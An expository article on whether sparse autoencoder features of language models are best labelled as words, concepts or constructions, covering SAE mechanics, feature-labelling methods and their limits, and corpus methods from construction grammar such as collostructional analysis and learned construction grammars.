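# Construction grammar as a vocabulary for describing the features of language models

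## Sparse features, constructions and the problem of naming features

Construction grammar is a family of linguistic theories that treat a language as a set of constructions, which are learned pairings of form and meaning that range in size from a piece of a word to a whole sentence pattern. Charles Fillmore, Paul Kay and George Lakoff developed it in the 1980s, largely to account for idioms. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to split the internal activity of a language model into thousands or millions of components, called features. SAEs became a common way of studying language models only from 2023 on. Every feature needs a description before anyone can use it, and researchers have not agreed whether that description should be a word, a concept, or a pattern of the kind that construction grammarians write down.

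### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an activation, which is a list of numbers. The list has 512 numbers in Pythia-70M, a small open model used in much of the early work, and several thousand in large models. One can picture an activation as a point in a space with that many dimensions, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. An activation can extend more or less far along any direction in that space.

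A neuron, which is a single number inside the model, often fires in several unrelated contexts, so no short description fits it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) starts from this problem. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more things than it has dimensions by giving each thing its own direction instead of its own neuron. A space can have only as many exactly perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some of these directions are only nearly perpendicular and interfere with one another slightly. The interference does little harm as long as few of the things are present at once.

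Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, notes that neurons with mixed meanings can arise even in a network with enough neurons for everything it represents. It adds that methods designed to undo superposition can return readable features even when there was no superposition. A set of readable features is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the model itself uses those features.

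### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes an activation apart and puts it back together. Call the activation x, the rebuilt version x̂, and the list of feature strengths z. The two steps, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sets them out in slightly different symbols, are:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, multiplies the activation by a matrix of learned weights, adds a list of learned offsets, and applies a simple function σ, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. The result has one entry per feature, and many more entries than the activation has. The second line, the decoder, adds together the columns of W_dec, each of which is a direction in the activation space, in proportion to their strengths, and then adds a fixed offset. The columns make up the dictionary, and a feature is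 one of these directions together with its strength at each token.

Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, a constant λ times the sum of the strengths. Counting the active features would measure sparsity more directly, but small changes in the weights rarely change the count, so training couldn't use it to determine how to adjust them. Researchers usually also fix the length of every dictionary direction at one. Otherwise training could lower the penalty by shrinking all the strengths and lengthening all the directions, with no gain in sparsity.

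In a toy example that illustrates both terms, the activation has two numbers and the dictionary has three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for computer code, (−0.5, 0.866) for court cases and (−0.5, −0.866) for recipes. The encoder uses the same three directions, with all offsets at zero. If a passage from a court judgment produces the activation (−1, 1.732), its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1. ReLU sets the negative values to zero, giving strengths of (0, 2, 0), and the decoder returns twice the court-case direction, which equals the original activation.

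The strengths (1, 3, 1) would rebuild that point equally well, because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. Only the penalty separates the two solutions. With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 0.2 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so training favours "court case" over "mostly court case, with some code and some cooking".

A court judgment about software might have code at strength 2 and court cases at strength 1. The activation is then (1.5, 0.866), the three products are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the recovered strengths are (1.5, 0, 0). The court-case feature is lost, and the rebuilt point is off by 0.866. Different encoder weights would fix the result for this pair but introduce errors for another. Superposition causes this interference, which is why the scheme depends on features that seldom occur together.

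Real dictionaries are far larger. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), a study of how multilingual models select their output language, uses dictionaries of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand features, with some hundreds active on a given activation. Many current SAEs also replace the penalty on summed strengths, because it lowers the strength of features that are plainly present. According to Barez and colleagues, the common substitutes are the top-k SAE, which keeps only the k largest strengths (k is often between 32 and 150), and the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold for each feature and sets any strength below it to zero.

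### How features get their labels

The loss does not refer to meaning, so training produces only a numbered list of directions. Labels describing what each feature is have to be added separately. A hundred thousand features are too many to label by hand, so researchers mostly use another language model to write the labels.

The standard procedure for naming features comes from a method that a team at OpenAI introduced in 2023 for neurons. Researchers run a large body of text through the model under study and collect the passages where a feature is strongest. A second language model reads these passages and describes what they share. To score the description, the researchers give it to a language model along with new passages and ask the model to guess the feature's strength on each token. The score is the correlation between the guesses and the true strengths, so it is 1 if the guesses are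 perfect and about 0 if the description doesn't help.

Cunningham and colleagues printed the procedure's results for the first five features in one of their dictionaries. The label "Legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, one about parts of personal names, especially surnames, scored 0.33, and one about the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55. The highest score, 0.57, went to a label that combined the number 5 with weaker activation on personal names and some nouns. "Actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, which is worse than a useless label would score. Across larger samples, their SAE features still scored well above neurons, random directions and two older ways of decomposing activations, but the advantage shrank in later layers and was minimal in the last.

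Other versions of the procedure give the models a different task. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what SAEs are good for, describes a basic approach in which the labelling model sees texts where the feature is strong alongside texts where it is weak, and names what the first group shares. A scoring model then marks which texts in a further set contain the named concept, and the score measures how well those marks agree with the feature. This yes-or-no judgement is easier than guessing a strength for every token, so scores from the two methods are not directly comparable.

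Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, give several reasons to be cautious about the labels. They report that in the original work on neurons, only about 1,000 of 307,200 labels scored 0.8 or better. They also note that labelling models tend to write broad, generic summaries, that changing the prompt or the labelling model can change the label, and that a high score may reflect the guessing model's skill as much as the quality of the description. The low scores are for neurons, which are harder to describe than SAE features, but the other problems apply to features as well.

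Two more weaknesses of the labelling procedure matter for constructions. Cunningham and colleagues observed that the labelling models of 2023 sometimes had difficulty with patterns that depend on the previous or next token instead of the current one, and that the procedure gave those models no information about how a feature affects the output. Labelling models have improved a great deal since, but the basic approach in Peng and colleagues still shows them only input texts. A pattern with an open position is a relation among neighbouring tokens, and a construction pairs a form with a use. A procedure with these gaps would probably return words and topics fairly often, even where a pattern would be the better description, so the prevalence of such labels is poor evidence about what features are.

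### Probes, ablation and steering

A label written from activating texts is a hypothesis, which researchers can check with other tools. One is the probe, a simple classifier, usually linear, that is trained to predict some property from a model's activations. To find out whether a layer carries the tense of a sentence, researchers train a probe on the layer's activations for sentences of known tense and test it on new ones. Success shows that the layer contains information about tense, but not that the model uses it, so Barez and colleagues recommend using probes to generate hypotheses and not to settle causal claims.

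Ablation removes a feature from the activation, runs the remaining layers, and compares the output with the original. In the toy case, this means setting the court-case strength to zero before the next layer. If predictions about courts get worse, the model was relying on the feature, but if nothing changes, the test is inconclusive because the model may also hold the same information elsewhere.

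Steering instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation, x + αd, where d is the direction and α sets the strength. In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Anthropic turned up a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature, and a chatbot worked the bridge into all its answers. Such an effect shows that the direction influences the output, but not how, because strong steering can also disturb other features or act through pathways the model does not normally use.

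Barez and colleagues combine such interventions into three checks on a feature and its label. Removing the feature should remove the behaviour the label names, activating only that feature should produce the behaviour, and the effects should match the label without extending to anything else. Few of the hundreds of thousands of published labels have been tested in all three ways.

The same kinds of test have damaged the reputation of SAEs. Peng and colleagues review two large comparisons from 2025. In one, classifiers that used SAE features did no better than classifiers that used the raw activations across 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. In the other, which covered 500 concepts, four simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting a concept, and prompting beat them at steering. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give SAE research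 a lower priority. Peng and colleagues reply that in all these tasks the researcher already knew which concept to look for. They argue that SAEs do better when the researcher wants to find concepts they hadn't thought of, such as the qualities of a headline that predict clicks.

Researchers are still divided along these lines in late 2026. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) says that SAEs often yield meaningful features but that their efficacy is debated. Barez and colleagues call them a standard tool with systematic failure modes, and advise researchers to present a dictionary as one workable decomposition among several. If Peng and colleagues are right that SAEs are most useful for discovering unknown concepts, labels matter more than the negative results might suggest, because someone searching a model for the unexpected has only the labels to go by. Training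 a classifier for a known concept doesn't require a name for each feature.

### Constructions, slots and schematicity

Linguists also have to list units and say what each one is, and construction grammar is one way to do this. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) defines a construction as "a learned association between a formal pattern and a range of related functions". Words, idioms and general sentence patterns all fit this definition. Under an older, stricter definition, a pattern counted as a construction only if something about its form or function could not be predicted from its parts.

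*Dancing with Deer* (2025), a paper on multiword expressions, describes the form of a construction as its fixed elements and the positions of its open slots relative to them. The word or phrase that occupies a slot is its filler. Constructions differ in schematicity, which is how much of a construction is slots rather than fixed wording. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) arranges its standard examples along this scale, from single words through idioms to patterns with no fixed content words.

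| Construction | Example | Form | Slots | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed idiom | "give the devil his due" | every word fixed, apart from the verb's ending | none | admit the merits of someone one dislikes |
| Comparative correlative | "the longer this goes on, the worse it gets" | the X-er …, the Y-er … | two comparatives, each with an optional clause | as one thing changes in degree, so does the other |
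| Ditransitive | "she baked him a cake" | subject, verb, object, object | all four positions | someone causes, or means to cause, another to receive something |

Speakers have to learn the idiom's meaning as a whole, as they would a long word's, because they can't work it out from the literal references to the devil and the debt.

In the comparative correlative, which Goldberg and Suttle (2015) list as the covariational conditional, only the two instances of "the" and the comparative forms stay constant. The slots can be filled in endless ways, but "longer" and "more patient" fit where "long" does not. The pattern as a whole, rather than any single word, conveys that two things vary together.

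The ditransitive has no fixed words, only an order of parts, but it also contributes meaning. "Bake" describes what happens to a cake in an oven and involves no recipient, yet in "she baked him a cake" the cake is meant for him. Construction grammarians find it simpler to attach the idea of transfer to the pattern itself than to give "bake" a second sense, "cook with the intention of handing over", because then every other verb in the pattern would need a second sense too.

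In construction grammar, meaning covers more than content. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* lists several functions of constructions, including asking a question, expressing surprise or disapproval, putting part of a sentence in the background, and marking a register or dialect. This breadth is part of the appeal for anyone describing a dictionary of features, since one kind of unit covers a word, a turn of phrase and a tone of voice. It is also a reason for caution, because a notion this broad can be made to fit almost any feature after the fact.

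### One feature and three possible names

A construction has a form, which is its pattern, and a function, which is its meaning or use. Features appear to have two parallel sides, the texts that activate them and the change they make to the model's output. The idea that this similarity is more than superficial is a hypothesis.

Feature 556 in one of the dictionaries of Cunningham and colleagues fires on apostrophes. When they ablated it, the prediction of the token "s" fell most, as one would expect if the model uses the feature to complete "Anna'" as "Anna's" or "let'" as "let's".

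The obvious label for feature 556 is the punctuation mark it fires on, "apostrophe". But the feature does not fire on every apostrophe, so someone who knew only the label would predict activation in the wrong places. Cunningham and colleagues found other features for the apostrophe in "I'll" and "they'll" and for the one in "don't" and "wouldn't".

A concept label such as "possession" fits "Anna's coat" but not "let's". It also wrongly implies that the feature would respond to "my coat" or "the coat belongs to Anna", which contain no apostrophe.

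The remaining candidate is a pattern with a slot, "[X]'s". It covers "Anna's" and "let's", excludes "they'll" and "don't", and specifies that an "s" comes next. It describes the form better than the other two labels but is incomplete as a construction, because "Anna's coat" and "let's go" share a form without sharing a meaning. A construction grammarian would list at least two constructions here, and nothing in the published results suggests that the feature distinguishes them. It is also uncertain whether the slot is open. The feature could depend on a long list of familiar preceding words, in which case it would stay at zero after an invented name. The three labels therefore predict different behaviour on texts that nobody has yet tried, so the choice among them is partly empirical.

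Researchers do not make the choice consistently. Peng and colleagues' reprinted examples of labels include "Rabbit", "Something that ends in 'it'" and a label for how-to questions or instructions. The first describes a thing, the second a spelling, and the third something close to a construction. Feldhus and Kopf use "concept" for all of these kinds of feature, including words that begin with "anti-", direct objects and the names of capital cities. Barez and colleagues go further and define a feature by the concept it goes with, while allowing that the concept may have no natural human description. They also list the matter among the field's open problems. In their example, calling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect the labeller's choices as much as how the network works.

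There are four main views on how to name features. The first is that features are best described as constructions, because both seem to range from fixed wording to open patterns. The second is that words and concepts are good enough, and the awkward cases need better labels of the same kind. The third is that the vocabulary should develop from the features themselves rather than start from human language, with new words coined for machine concepts where necessary. The fourth is that single features are the wrong thing to name, because training a second dictionary on the same model can produce a substantially different set of features.

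## The case for constructions and the corpus evidence behind it

The proposal to describe features as constructions borrows a unit that constructionist linguists have defended for four decades and tested mostly on large collections of text. In 1988 Fillmore, Kay and Mary Catherine O'Connor published a long study of the idiom "let alone" that already contains the outline of the later theory.

### From "let alone" to the rest of grammar

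Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor were arguing against generative grammar, the tradition that Noam Chomsky founded in the 1950s. Generative linguists separate the lexicon, which lists words and their meanings, from a set of rules that arranges words without regard to what they mean. Idioms fit neither well. According to *Dancing with Deer*, generative linguists usually put them in the lexicon as frozen chunks, but many aren't frozen. "The beans that Nathan spilled" keeps its idiomatic meaning, while "the bucket that Grandpa kicked" sounds as if it is about a bucket. A lexicon that records this difference has to contain some syntax, so it is no longer separate from the rules.

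"Let alone" is rigid in one place and free nearly everywhere else. In "I doubt you could get Fred to eat squid, let alone Louise", neither of the two words can change and nothing can come between them, but the words around them can vary endlessly. Fillmore, Kay and O'Connor wrote the pattern as a template:

F ⟨ X A Y let alone B ⟩

A and B are the two things the speaker compares, here Fred and Louise. X and Y are the rest of the clause, "you could get" and "to eat squid", which set up a scale with A and B as points on it. F is the speaker's stance towards the whole, here "I doubt". The template itself means that the speaker doubts the claim about A and doubts the claim about B even more. Someone could know every other word and rule of English and still not know this.

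A template of this kind needs fixed words, open slots, conditions on the fillers and a meaning for the whole. An ordinary sentence pattern needs the same parts, with fewer fixed words. A grammar that can describe "let alone" can therefore describe ordinary patterns too, without a second system of meaningless rules. This argument from economy shows that one kind of unit could be enough for a language, but it doesn't settle whether patterns with no fixed words carry meanings.

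Goldberg argued in a 1995 book that constructions themselves carry meaning, with the ditransitive as a main example. In a lecture, *Lessons from LLMs for Human Language*, Goldberg (2026) illustrates this with an invented verb. In "she mooped him something", "moop" seems to mean roughly "give", though no dictionary entry for the verb could have supplied that meaning. The ditransitive also requires its first object to be someone who can receive things. "Joe sent a package to London" is about a place, but "Joe sent London a package" makes London sound like a person or an office.

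In *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg contrast constructions with rules. They define a rule as having variables that accept any member of a category, regardless of frequency, similarity or context. The slots of a construction are more selective, and they can also change the meaning of what fills them. In "three rest stops ago", the word "ago" turns a series of places into a stretch of time. "50 is the new 40" makes sense as a case of "X is the new Y", but "orange is the new oil" doesn't, because X has to play the cultural role that Y used to play, and no part of speech captures that condition. They propose that a speaker of any language masters hundreds of thousands of constructions.

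William Croft took the idea further in the 2001 book *Radical Construction Grammar*. Croft argues that constructions are basic and define categories such as noun, subject and direct object, which therefore differ from one language to another. Most linguists instead treat these categories as building blocks that many constructions share. If Croft is right, "direct object" is not a theory-neutral label for a feature, because the term has no meaning apart from the constructions of a particular language.

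People who use template notation admit that it has limits. In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models* (2024), Goldberg recalls an attempt to define "drink" as causing liquid to move into one's mouth, a definition that also covers gargling. Goldberg treats symbols such as N and V as shorthand for readers who already know the language. The same caution applies to templates used to describe features. "[X] is the new [Y]" may be a correct description of a feature but give little information about which fillers will make it fire.

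### Five parallels with features

Constructionists' accounts of their unit contain five properties that sparse features also seem to have.

| Property | Constructions | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and open parts | "let alone" fixes two words and leaves the rest open | some fire on one word, others on a pattern such as "[X]'s" |
| No wall between lexicon and grammar | words, idioms and sentence patterns are units of one kind | one dictionary has entries for rabbits, word endings and instructions |
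| Pairing with a function | each form has a conventional range of uses | some fire on certain texts and also change the output |
| Gradience | instances can be more or less typical and acceptable | each has a strength at every token |
| Links in a network | general patterns connect to familiar instances | directions can lie nearer to or further from one another |

Nobody seems to have argued for this whole set of parallels in print. Constructionists' published work concerns language models as wholes. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* suggests that models master a network of constructions and calls for research on how constructions relate to one another inside them. Goldberg reports that ditransitive sentences and their counterparts with "to" produce distinguishable activations in Pythia-1.4B, a larger version of Pythia-70M. Neither work compares constructions with the entries of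 an SAE dictionary. As of late 2026, no published study appears to have labelled such a dictionary with constructions and scored those labels against words or concepts.

The closest published work on patterns that mix fixed and open parts is *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*. It checks SAE features against targets such as "subject-actor" and "verb-see", each of which pairs a position in the sentence with the word that fills it. Such a target resembles a slot with its filler, although the paper describes it in terms of roles and fillers, not constructions.

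Construction grammar and SAE dictionaries both put vocabulary and grammar in a single inventory, but this parallel is weaker than it looks, because an SAE has only one kind of entry. Its dictionary would contain features for both rabbits and word endings even if the model handled vocabulary and grammar in quite separate ways.

Some evidence counts against the idea that features pair a form with a function. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) alters features to see what changes. In Pythia-70M, more features marked plural nouns than affected the form of the verb. The surplus features might do something else, but they mark a form without helping to determine the verb's form.

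The parallel between features and constructions as gradient so far rests on using "gradient" in two senses. A feature is gradient in that its strength is a number at one token of one text. Linguists who call constructions gradient mean that people find some instances better than others. The two senses would line up if a feature for "X is the new Y" fired strongly on "50 is the new 40" and weakly on "103 is the new 101", which makes sense only in an unusual context. This would be easy to test, but without such a test the parallel is only a suggestion.

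A raw dictionary of features doesn't include links between them. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) notes that early work expected a model to spread its directions as far apart as possible, while later studies suggest a more elaborate arrangement. But closeness between directions is very different from the links that constructionists describe, such as the one between a general pattern and its well-known instances. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* says that linguists usually present rules as an unstructured list. In this respect, a raw dictionary looks more like a set of rules than a network of constructions.

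### Are constructions by-products of general rules?

Many generative linguists accept that constructions are useful for description but deny that they are units of language. In their view, a language has a few very general principles, and "the passive" and "the relative clause" are names for what those principles produce together. Chomsky has taken this position since at least the early 1990s. A construction is then something like a rainbow, which anyone can describe but which optics explains through light and water drops alone.

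The objection implies a different kind of feature dictionary. If a model worked the way generative linguists describe, a relative clause would activate several general-purpose features, none specific to relative clauses. A construction label would then fit, at best, a group of features rather than a single one.

Constructionists reply that general rules allow far too many sentences. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* gives the examples "Explain them the problem" and "the tall winds hit the afraid boy", which people don't say even though the parts of speech are in the right places. A generative linguist can answer that the lexicon marks "explain" as a verb that doesn't take two objects. This answer works for each verb, but every such mark moves information from the rules to particular words, and a grammar with enough of them begins to resemble the one constructionists propose.

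Constructionists also have trouble with some patterns. The linguist Ray Jackendoff has argued that the verb-particle pattern, as in "look up", has no general function, because what "up" contributes varies so much from verb to verb. Goldberg replies that having many functions is different from having none, just as a word with several senses is not meaningless. This is reasonable for words, but it makes the claim that every construction has a function much harder to refute. Applying that claim to the features of language models raises the same problem.

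*Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* also concedes that if a language does have fully abstract rules that apply regardless of context, they count as fully abstract constructions. The two sides can then no longer disagree about whether general patterns exist, only about whether the use of those patterns depends on particular words. Linguists can test this by counting how often each word occurs in a pattern in a corpus.

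### Measuring which words a construction attracts

In *Collostructions*, Stefanowitsch and Gries (2003) introduced the standard way to measure how strongly one slot of a construction attracts or repels each word. They called it collostructional analysis, blending "collocation" and "construction".

The analyst first collects every instance of the construction and checks what fills the slot. Stefanowitsch and Gries use the pattern [N waiting to happen], which occurs 35 times in the British National Corpus, to show why this has to be done by hand. A program that counts neighbouring words wrongly counts "company" in "the accident at the heart of the company waiting to happen" and misses "recovery" in "the recovery has been waiting to happen". Another false hit, "horizon", would have ranked fifth among the nouns.

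For each word found in the slot, the analyst then fills in a table of four counts. These are the counts for "give" and the ditransitive in ICE-GB, a corpus of British English in which people have marked the grammatical structure of every sentence:

| | "give" | Other verbs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditransitive | 461 | 574 | 1,035 |
| Other constructions | 699 | 136,930 | 137,629 |
| Total | 1,160 | 137,504 | 138,664 |

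The next step is to work out how often "give" would occur in the ditransitive if verbs and constructions had nothing to do with each other. "Give" accounts for 1,160 of the 138,664 uses of verbs, or 0.84%, so it should account for 0.84% of the ditransitives as well:

expected count = (row total × column total) / grand total = (1,035 × 1,160) / 138,664 ≈ 8.7

The observed count is 461, about 53 times as many. The same sum gives an expected count for each of the other three cells.

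The last step is a test of how surprising the gap is. Stefanowitsch and Gries use the Fisher exact test, which keeps the row and column totals fixed and asks how often chance alone would produce a count at least this high. If someone picked 1,035 of the 138,664 verb uses at random and called them ditransitive, the probability that exactly k of them contained "give" would be

P(k) = C(1,160, k) × C(137,504, 1,035 − k) / C(138,664, 1,035)

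where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. The p-value is the sum of P(k) for every k from 461 up to 1,035. It is so small that the computer printed it as zero. Simpler tests rely on approximations that fail for rare events, and most of the words in any slot occur there only once or twice, so the exact calculation is worth the effort.

Repeating the procedure for every verb gives a ranking. "Give" comes first, followed by "tell", with a p-value of about 10⁻¹²⁷, and then "send", "offer", "show", "cost" and "teach". Most of these verbs involve some kind of transfer, which is the meaning constructionists had already assigned to the pattern. But Stefanowitsch and Gries count only four or five attracted verbs besides "give" that mean a plain transfer, among them "send", "award" and "lend". "Tell" and "teach" qualify if communication is a transfer of ideas, "promise" if a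 future transfer counts, and "deny" if a refused transfer counts. They conclude that the ditransitive has a family of related senses. A sceptic could object that a family that includes both giving and refusing to give can accommodate almost any verb with a recipient.

Other results are more convincing because they were unexpected. In ICE-GB, the verbs that the imperative attracts most are "let", "see", "look", "listen" and "worry" (always in "don't worry"). Speakers mostly seem to use imperatives to direct attention and offer advice. Textbooks describe the imperative as a way of getting someone to do what the speaker wants, and their favourite example is "pass the salt", but "pass" ranks 187th. Linguists who trusted their intuition had misdescribed the function of one of the most common patterns in English, and a language model that guesses a feature's function from a few texts could easily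 make the same mistake.

A definition can also confuse a construction's meaning with that of its usual fillers. One dictionary defines "an accident waiting to happen" as a likely cause of danger, and "accident" and "disaster" fill 26 of the 35 noun slots in the corpus examples of [N waiting to happen]. But the corpus also has a recovery, a dream and an event waiting to happen, so the danger comes from the usual nouns. Stefanowitsch and Gries therefore suggest a neutral definition, that the thing will almost certainly occur and that this is already obvious. A labelling model shown only the texts that activated a feature most strongly could make the same mistake and write "accidents and disasters" for a feature that responds to the pattern in general.

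The method can also find a function for a form that has no agreed description. *Collostructional Analysis* (Gilquin and Gries, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a study by Beate Hampe of sentences with an object followed by a second noun phrase that describes it, such as "they called him a liar". Hampe found that the pattern attracts "call", "name" and "term", and proposed a separate construction meaning "X says that Y is Z". Someone naming an unlabelled feature also starts with a set of instances and no description.

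### What the associations prove

Stefanowitsch and Gries conclude from the counts that sentence patterns have meanings. If the patterns were meaningless templates, they argue, speakers would insert words into them freely and no associations would appear. Associations appear even for the past tense, which attracts "say" and repels "know", though they admit that they can't explain most of the past tense's associations.

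The counts show that grammar and vocabulary depend on each other in use, but however low the p-values, they don't show that speakers store the pattern as a unit. The test's null hypothesis is that verbs and patterns are independent, which neither side believes. A generative linguist whose lexicon marks "give" as a verb with two objects also expects to find it in the ditransitive. Subject matter can produce associations too, since people tell stories in the past tense and stories often report what people said.

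This gap matters less for language models because they learn by predicting the next token. If a verb is 53 times as common in a pattern as expected by chance, that association helps with prediction whichever theory of grammar is right. Training therefore favors representing which fillers are unusually common in a pattern. This doesn't establish whether a model stores the fillers and the pattern together in a single feature.

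Gries himself has since become more critical of the p-value because it mixes the strength of an association with the amount of data. "Accident" fills 14 of the 35 slots (40%) in [N waiting to happen], which gives a p-value of about 10⁻³⁴. If it had filled 8 of 20 slots, also 40%, the p-value would have been about 10⁻²⁰. Gilquin and Gries still find the single number useful for exploration, but for theoretical work they recommend reporting frequency and each direction of association separately.

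The association between a word and a construction can be much stronger in one direction than in the other. A common measure is ΔP, the probability of one thing when another is present minus its probability when the other is absent. For "give" and the ditransitive, the two directions are similar. The ditransitive accounts for 39.7% of uses of "give" and 0.4% of uses of other verbs, so ΔP from verb to construction is 0.39, and in the opposite direction it is 0.44. For "accident" and [N waiting to happen], ΔP is 0.40 from construction to noun but less than 0.002 from noun to construction. A feature that detects the word and a feature that detects the phrase would fire together on 40% of the phrase's instances, but on only about one in 600 uses of the word. Someone who saw only examples from that overlap could not tell the two features apart.

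Gilquin and Gries list two further problems. First, "fold" and "process" rank high among imperatives, but each does so because of just one of the 500 files in the corpus. Second, recent work that puts confidence intervals on the measures suggests that many published rankings are much less certain than they looked. The extreme cases, such as "give" in the ditransitive, are reliable, but the order of verbs further down may not be.

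### Grammars learned from corpora

Collostructional analysis starts with a construction that the researcher has already picked. Since 2017, the linguist Jonathan Dunn has tried to make a computer find the constructions. *Construction Grammar and Language Models* (2023) divides Dunn's original algorithm into three stages: it generates candidates, identifies those whose parts are associated strongly enough, and evaluates the result.

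Candidates are sequences of slots. Each slot can require a particular word, a part of speech or a semantic class (a group of words with related meanings), so a four-word phrase such as "give me a hand" has 3⁴ = 81 possible descriptions, from the fixed idiom to a string of abstract categories. Dunn and Harish Tayyar Madabushi use a later version of the algorithm in *Learned Construction Grammars Converge Across Registers Given Increased Exposure* (2021). It searches these descriptions using a table of ΔP values and keeps those whose parts best predict one another.

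It then chooses among the survivors by minimum description length. The best grammar is the one that makes the following sum smallest:

L₁ (the space needed to write down the grammar) + L₂ (the space needed to write down the corpus with the grammar's help)

In an invented example, storing a template takes 60 bits and each use of it shortens the encoded corpus by 4 bits. Keeping the template is worthwhile only if it occurs more than 15 times, because the first 15 uses only make up for the bits needed to store it. The same test gives a definite answer for any pattern, and it balances the length of the grammar, which grows with each template, against the length of the encoded corpus, which useful templates reduce.

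An SAE's training loss also balances fit against simplicity. Minimum description length penalizes every entry in the grammar, used or not, but the SAE's sparsity penalty applies only to the features active on a given token. Researchers also set the number of dictionary entries before training. Training an SAE therefore gives no comparable reason to drop a rarely used entry.

*Production vs Perception* (2021) illustrates the notation of these grammars with the pattern DET ADJ [SEM=335], which means a determiner, an adjective and a word from semantic class 335. Because the class is identified only by a number, somebody has to look at its words and describe what they share to find out what the construction is about. Learning constructions from a corpus therefore does not by itself produce readable descriptions, and SAE features have the same labelling problem.

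*The Computational Learning of Construction Grammars* (2024), a review of the field, raises the more basic objection that Dunn's patterns do not map a form to a meaning, which constructionists require of a construction. The patterns use information about meaning to restrict their slots, but the pattern above specifies only which words can occur together and leaves out what a speaker conveys by combining them.

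Van Eecke and Beuls (2026), two contributors to that review, then tried to supply the other half in *A Method for Learning Large-Scale Computational Construction Grammars from Semantically Annotated Corpora*. They start from sentences in which human annotators have marked who did what to whom, using a scheme called PropBank that distinguishes the senses of each verb and lists the roles that go with each sense. An automatic parser adds the grammatical structure.

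Their example is "Old Li Jingtang still tells visitors old war stories". The annotation marks "tells" as the sense "pass along information", with a speaker, a hearer and an utterance. From this one sentence the algorithm builds three constructions:

- one that recognises the verb "tell" and notes that it can introduce an event;
- one that matches the order noun phrase, verb, noun phrase, noun phrase, and assigns a role to each noun phrase, without mentioning any particular verb;
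- one that supplies the sense "pass along information" when the other two occur together.

The three constructions, joined by links, are already enough to analyse "First, Moses told the people every command in the law". If a later sentence has the same arrangement with the verb "give", the algorithm reuses the second construction, links it to "give" and counts how often the two combine.

Van Eecke and Beuls applied this method to 154,391 utterances from news, talk shows, telephone calls, weblogs, email and reviews, with more than 440,000 annotated events. They obtained a network of 40,688 constructions: 9,800 that recognise verbs and other event words, 22,568 that describe arrangements and 8,320 that supply senses. To test the method, they held back 1,000 utterances, learned a new grammar from the rest, and compared its analyses of the unseen utterances with the human annotations. They measured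 the match with F1, which combines the share of the grammar's answers that were right with the share of right answers that it found. The grammar scored 76.25 out of 100 when only the exact verb sense counted as correct, and 79.96 when a neighbouring sense of the same verb also counted.

The grammar achieved these scores without any tuning, and they show that a large set of constructions can analyse ordinary text with fair accuracy. Van Eecke and Beuls report no results for a rival system on the same test, so the scores don't show that constructions are the best units for analysing text.

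The counts in the network are also relevant to the dispute with generative linguists. In the network, "give", "tell" and "show" are the most frequent verbs in the ditransitive, and "explain" does not appear there. "Tell" often occurs in the ditransitive when it means passing on information, but never when it means distinguishing, as in "I couldn't tell whether it was real". Van Eecke and Beuls suggest that the idea of transfer in "tell someone a story" may come from the pattern rather than the verb.

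They also report that construction frequencies, like word frequencies, follow Zipf's law, under which a few items are very common and most are very rare. The law holds even for the 22,568 arrangements, which contain no specific words. This fits the claim that lexicon and grammar are one system but supports it only weakly, because city sizes and many other things follow similar laws.

The method misses the meanings that make the strongest case for constructions, because PropBank ties every meaning to a particular word. In "the teacher shouted the children into a queue", the pattern conveys that the children moved, so the annotators had nowhere to record that meaning and the algorithm couldn't learn it. Other researchers are now adding meanings of this kind to annotation schemes. For now, the largest learned grammar covers the relation between verbs and their roles much better than the meanings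 that patterns add.

Hand-made inventories don't have this gap. Linguists are compiling lists of constructions, often called "constructicons", for English, German, Swedish, Russian, Japanese and Brazilian Portuguese. The entries have written definitions and annotated examples, so they are an obvious source of candidate labels for features.

### What counts as a construction?

Critics say that construction grammar has no reproducible test for what belongs on any such list. The criticism has some merit, because constructionists have changed the test more than once.

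Goldberg's older definition, from the 1990s, counted a pattern as a construction only if something about it could not be predicted from its parts or from the constructions already listed. Two linguists who start from different lists, or who consider the same patterns in a different order, can therefore end up with different inventories and no way to settle which is right. The definition also leaves out predictable phrases that people know as wholes. "Aunts and uncles" is perfectly predictable from its parts, but Goldberg cites evidence that speakers remember it as a unit.

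By 2006 Goldberg also counted predictable patterns as constructions if they were frequent enough. No one has established how frequent is enough, and raw frequency is a poor guide anyway. "Hazard a guess" occurs only 187 times in a billion words of American English. But "a guess" follows the verb "hazard" 49% of the time, and when Goldberg asked 20 adults to complete "I can't try to hazard", about half of them supplied "a guess". A frequency threshold strict enough to keep the list of constructions manageable would exclude this expression, even though speakers plainly know it.

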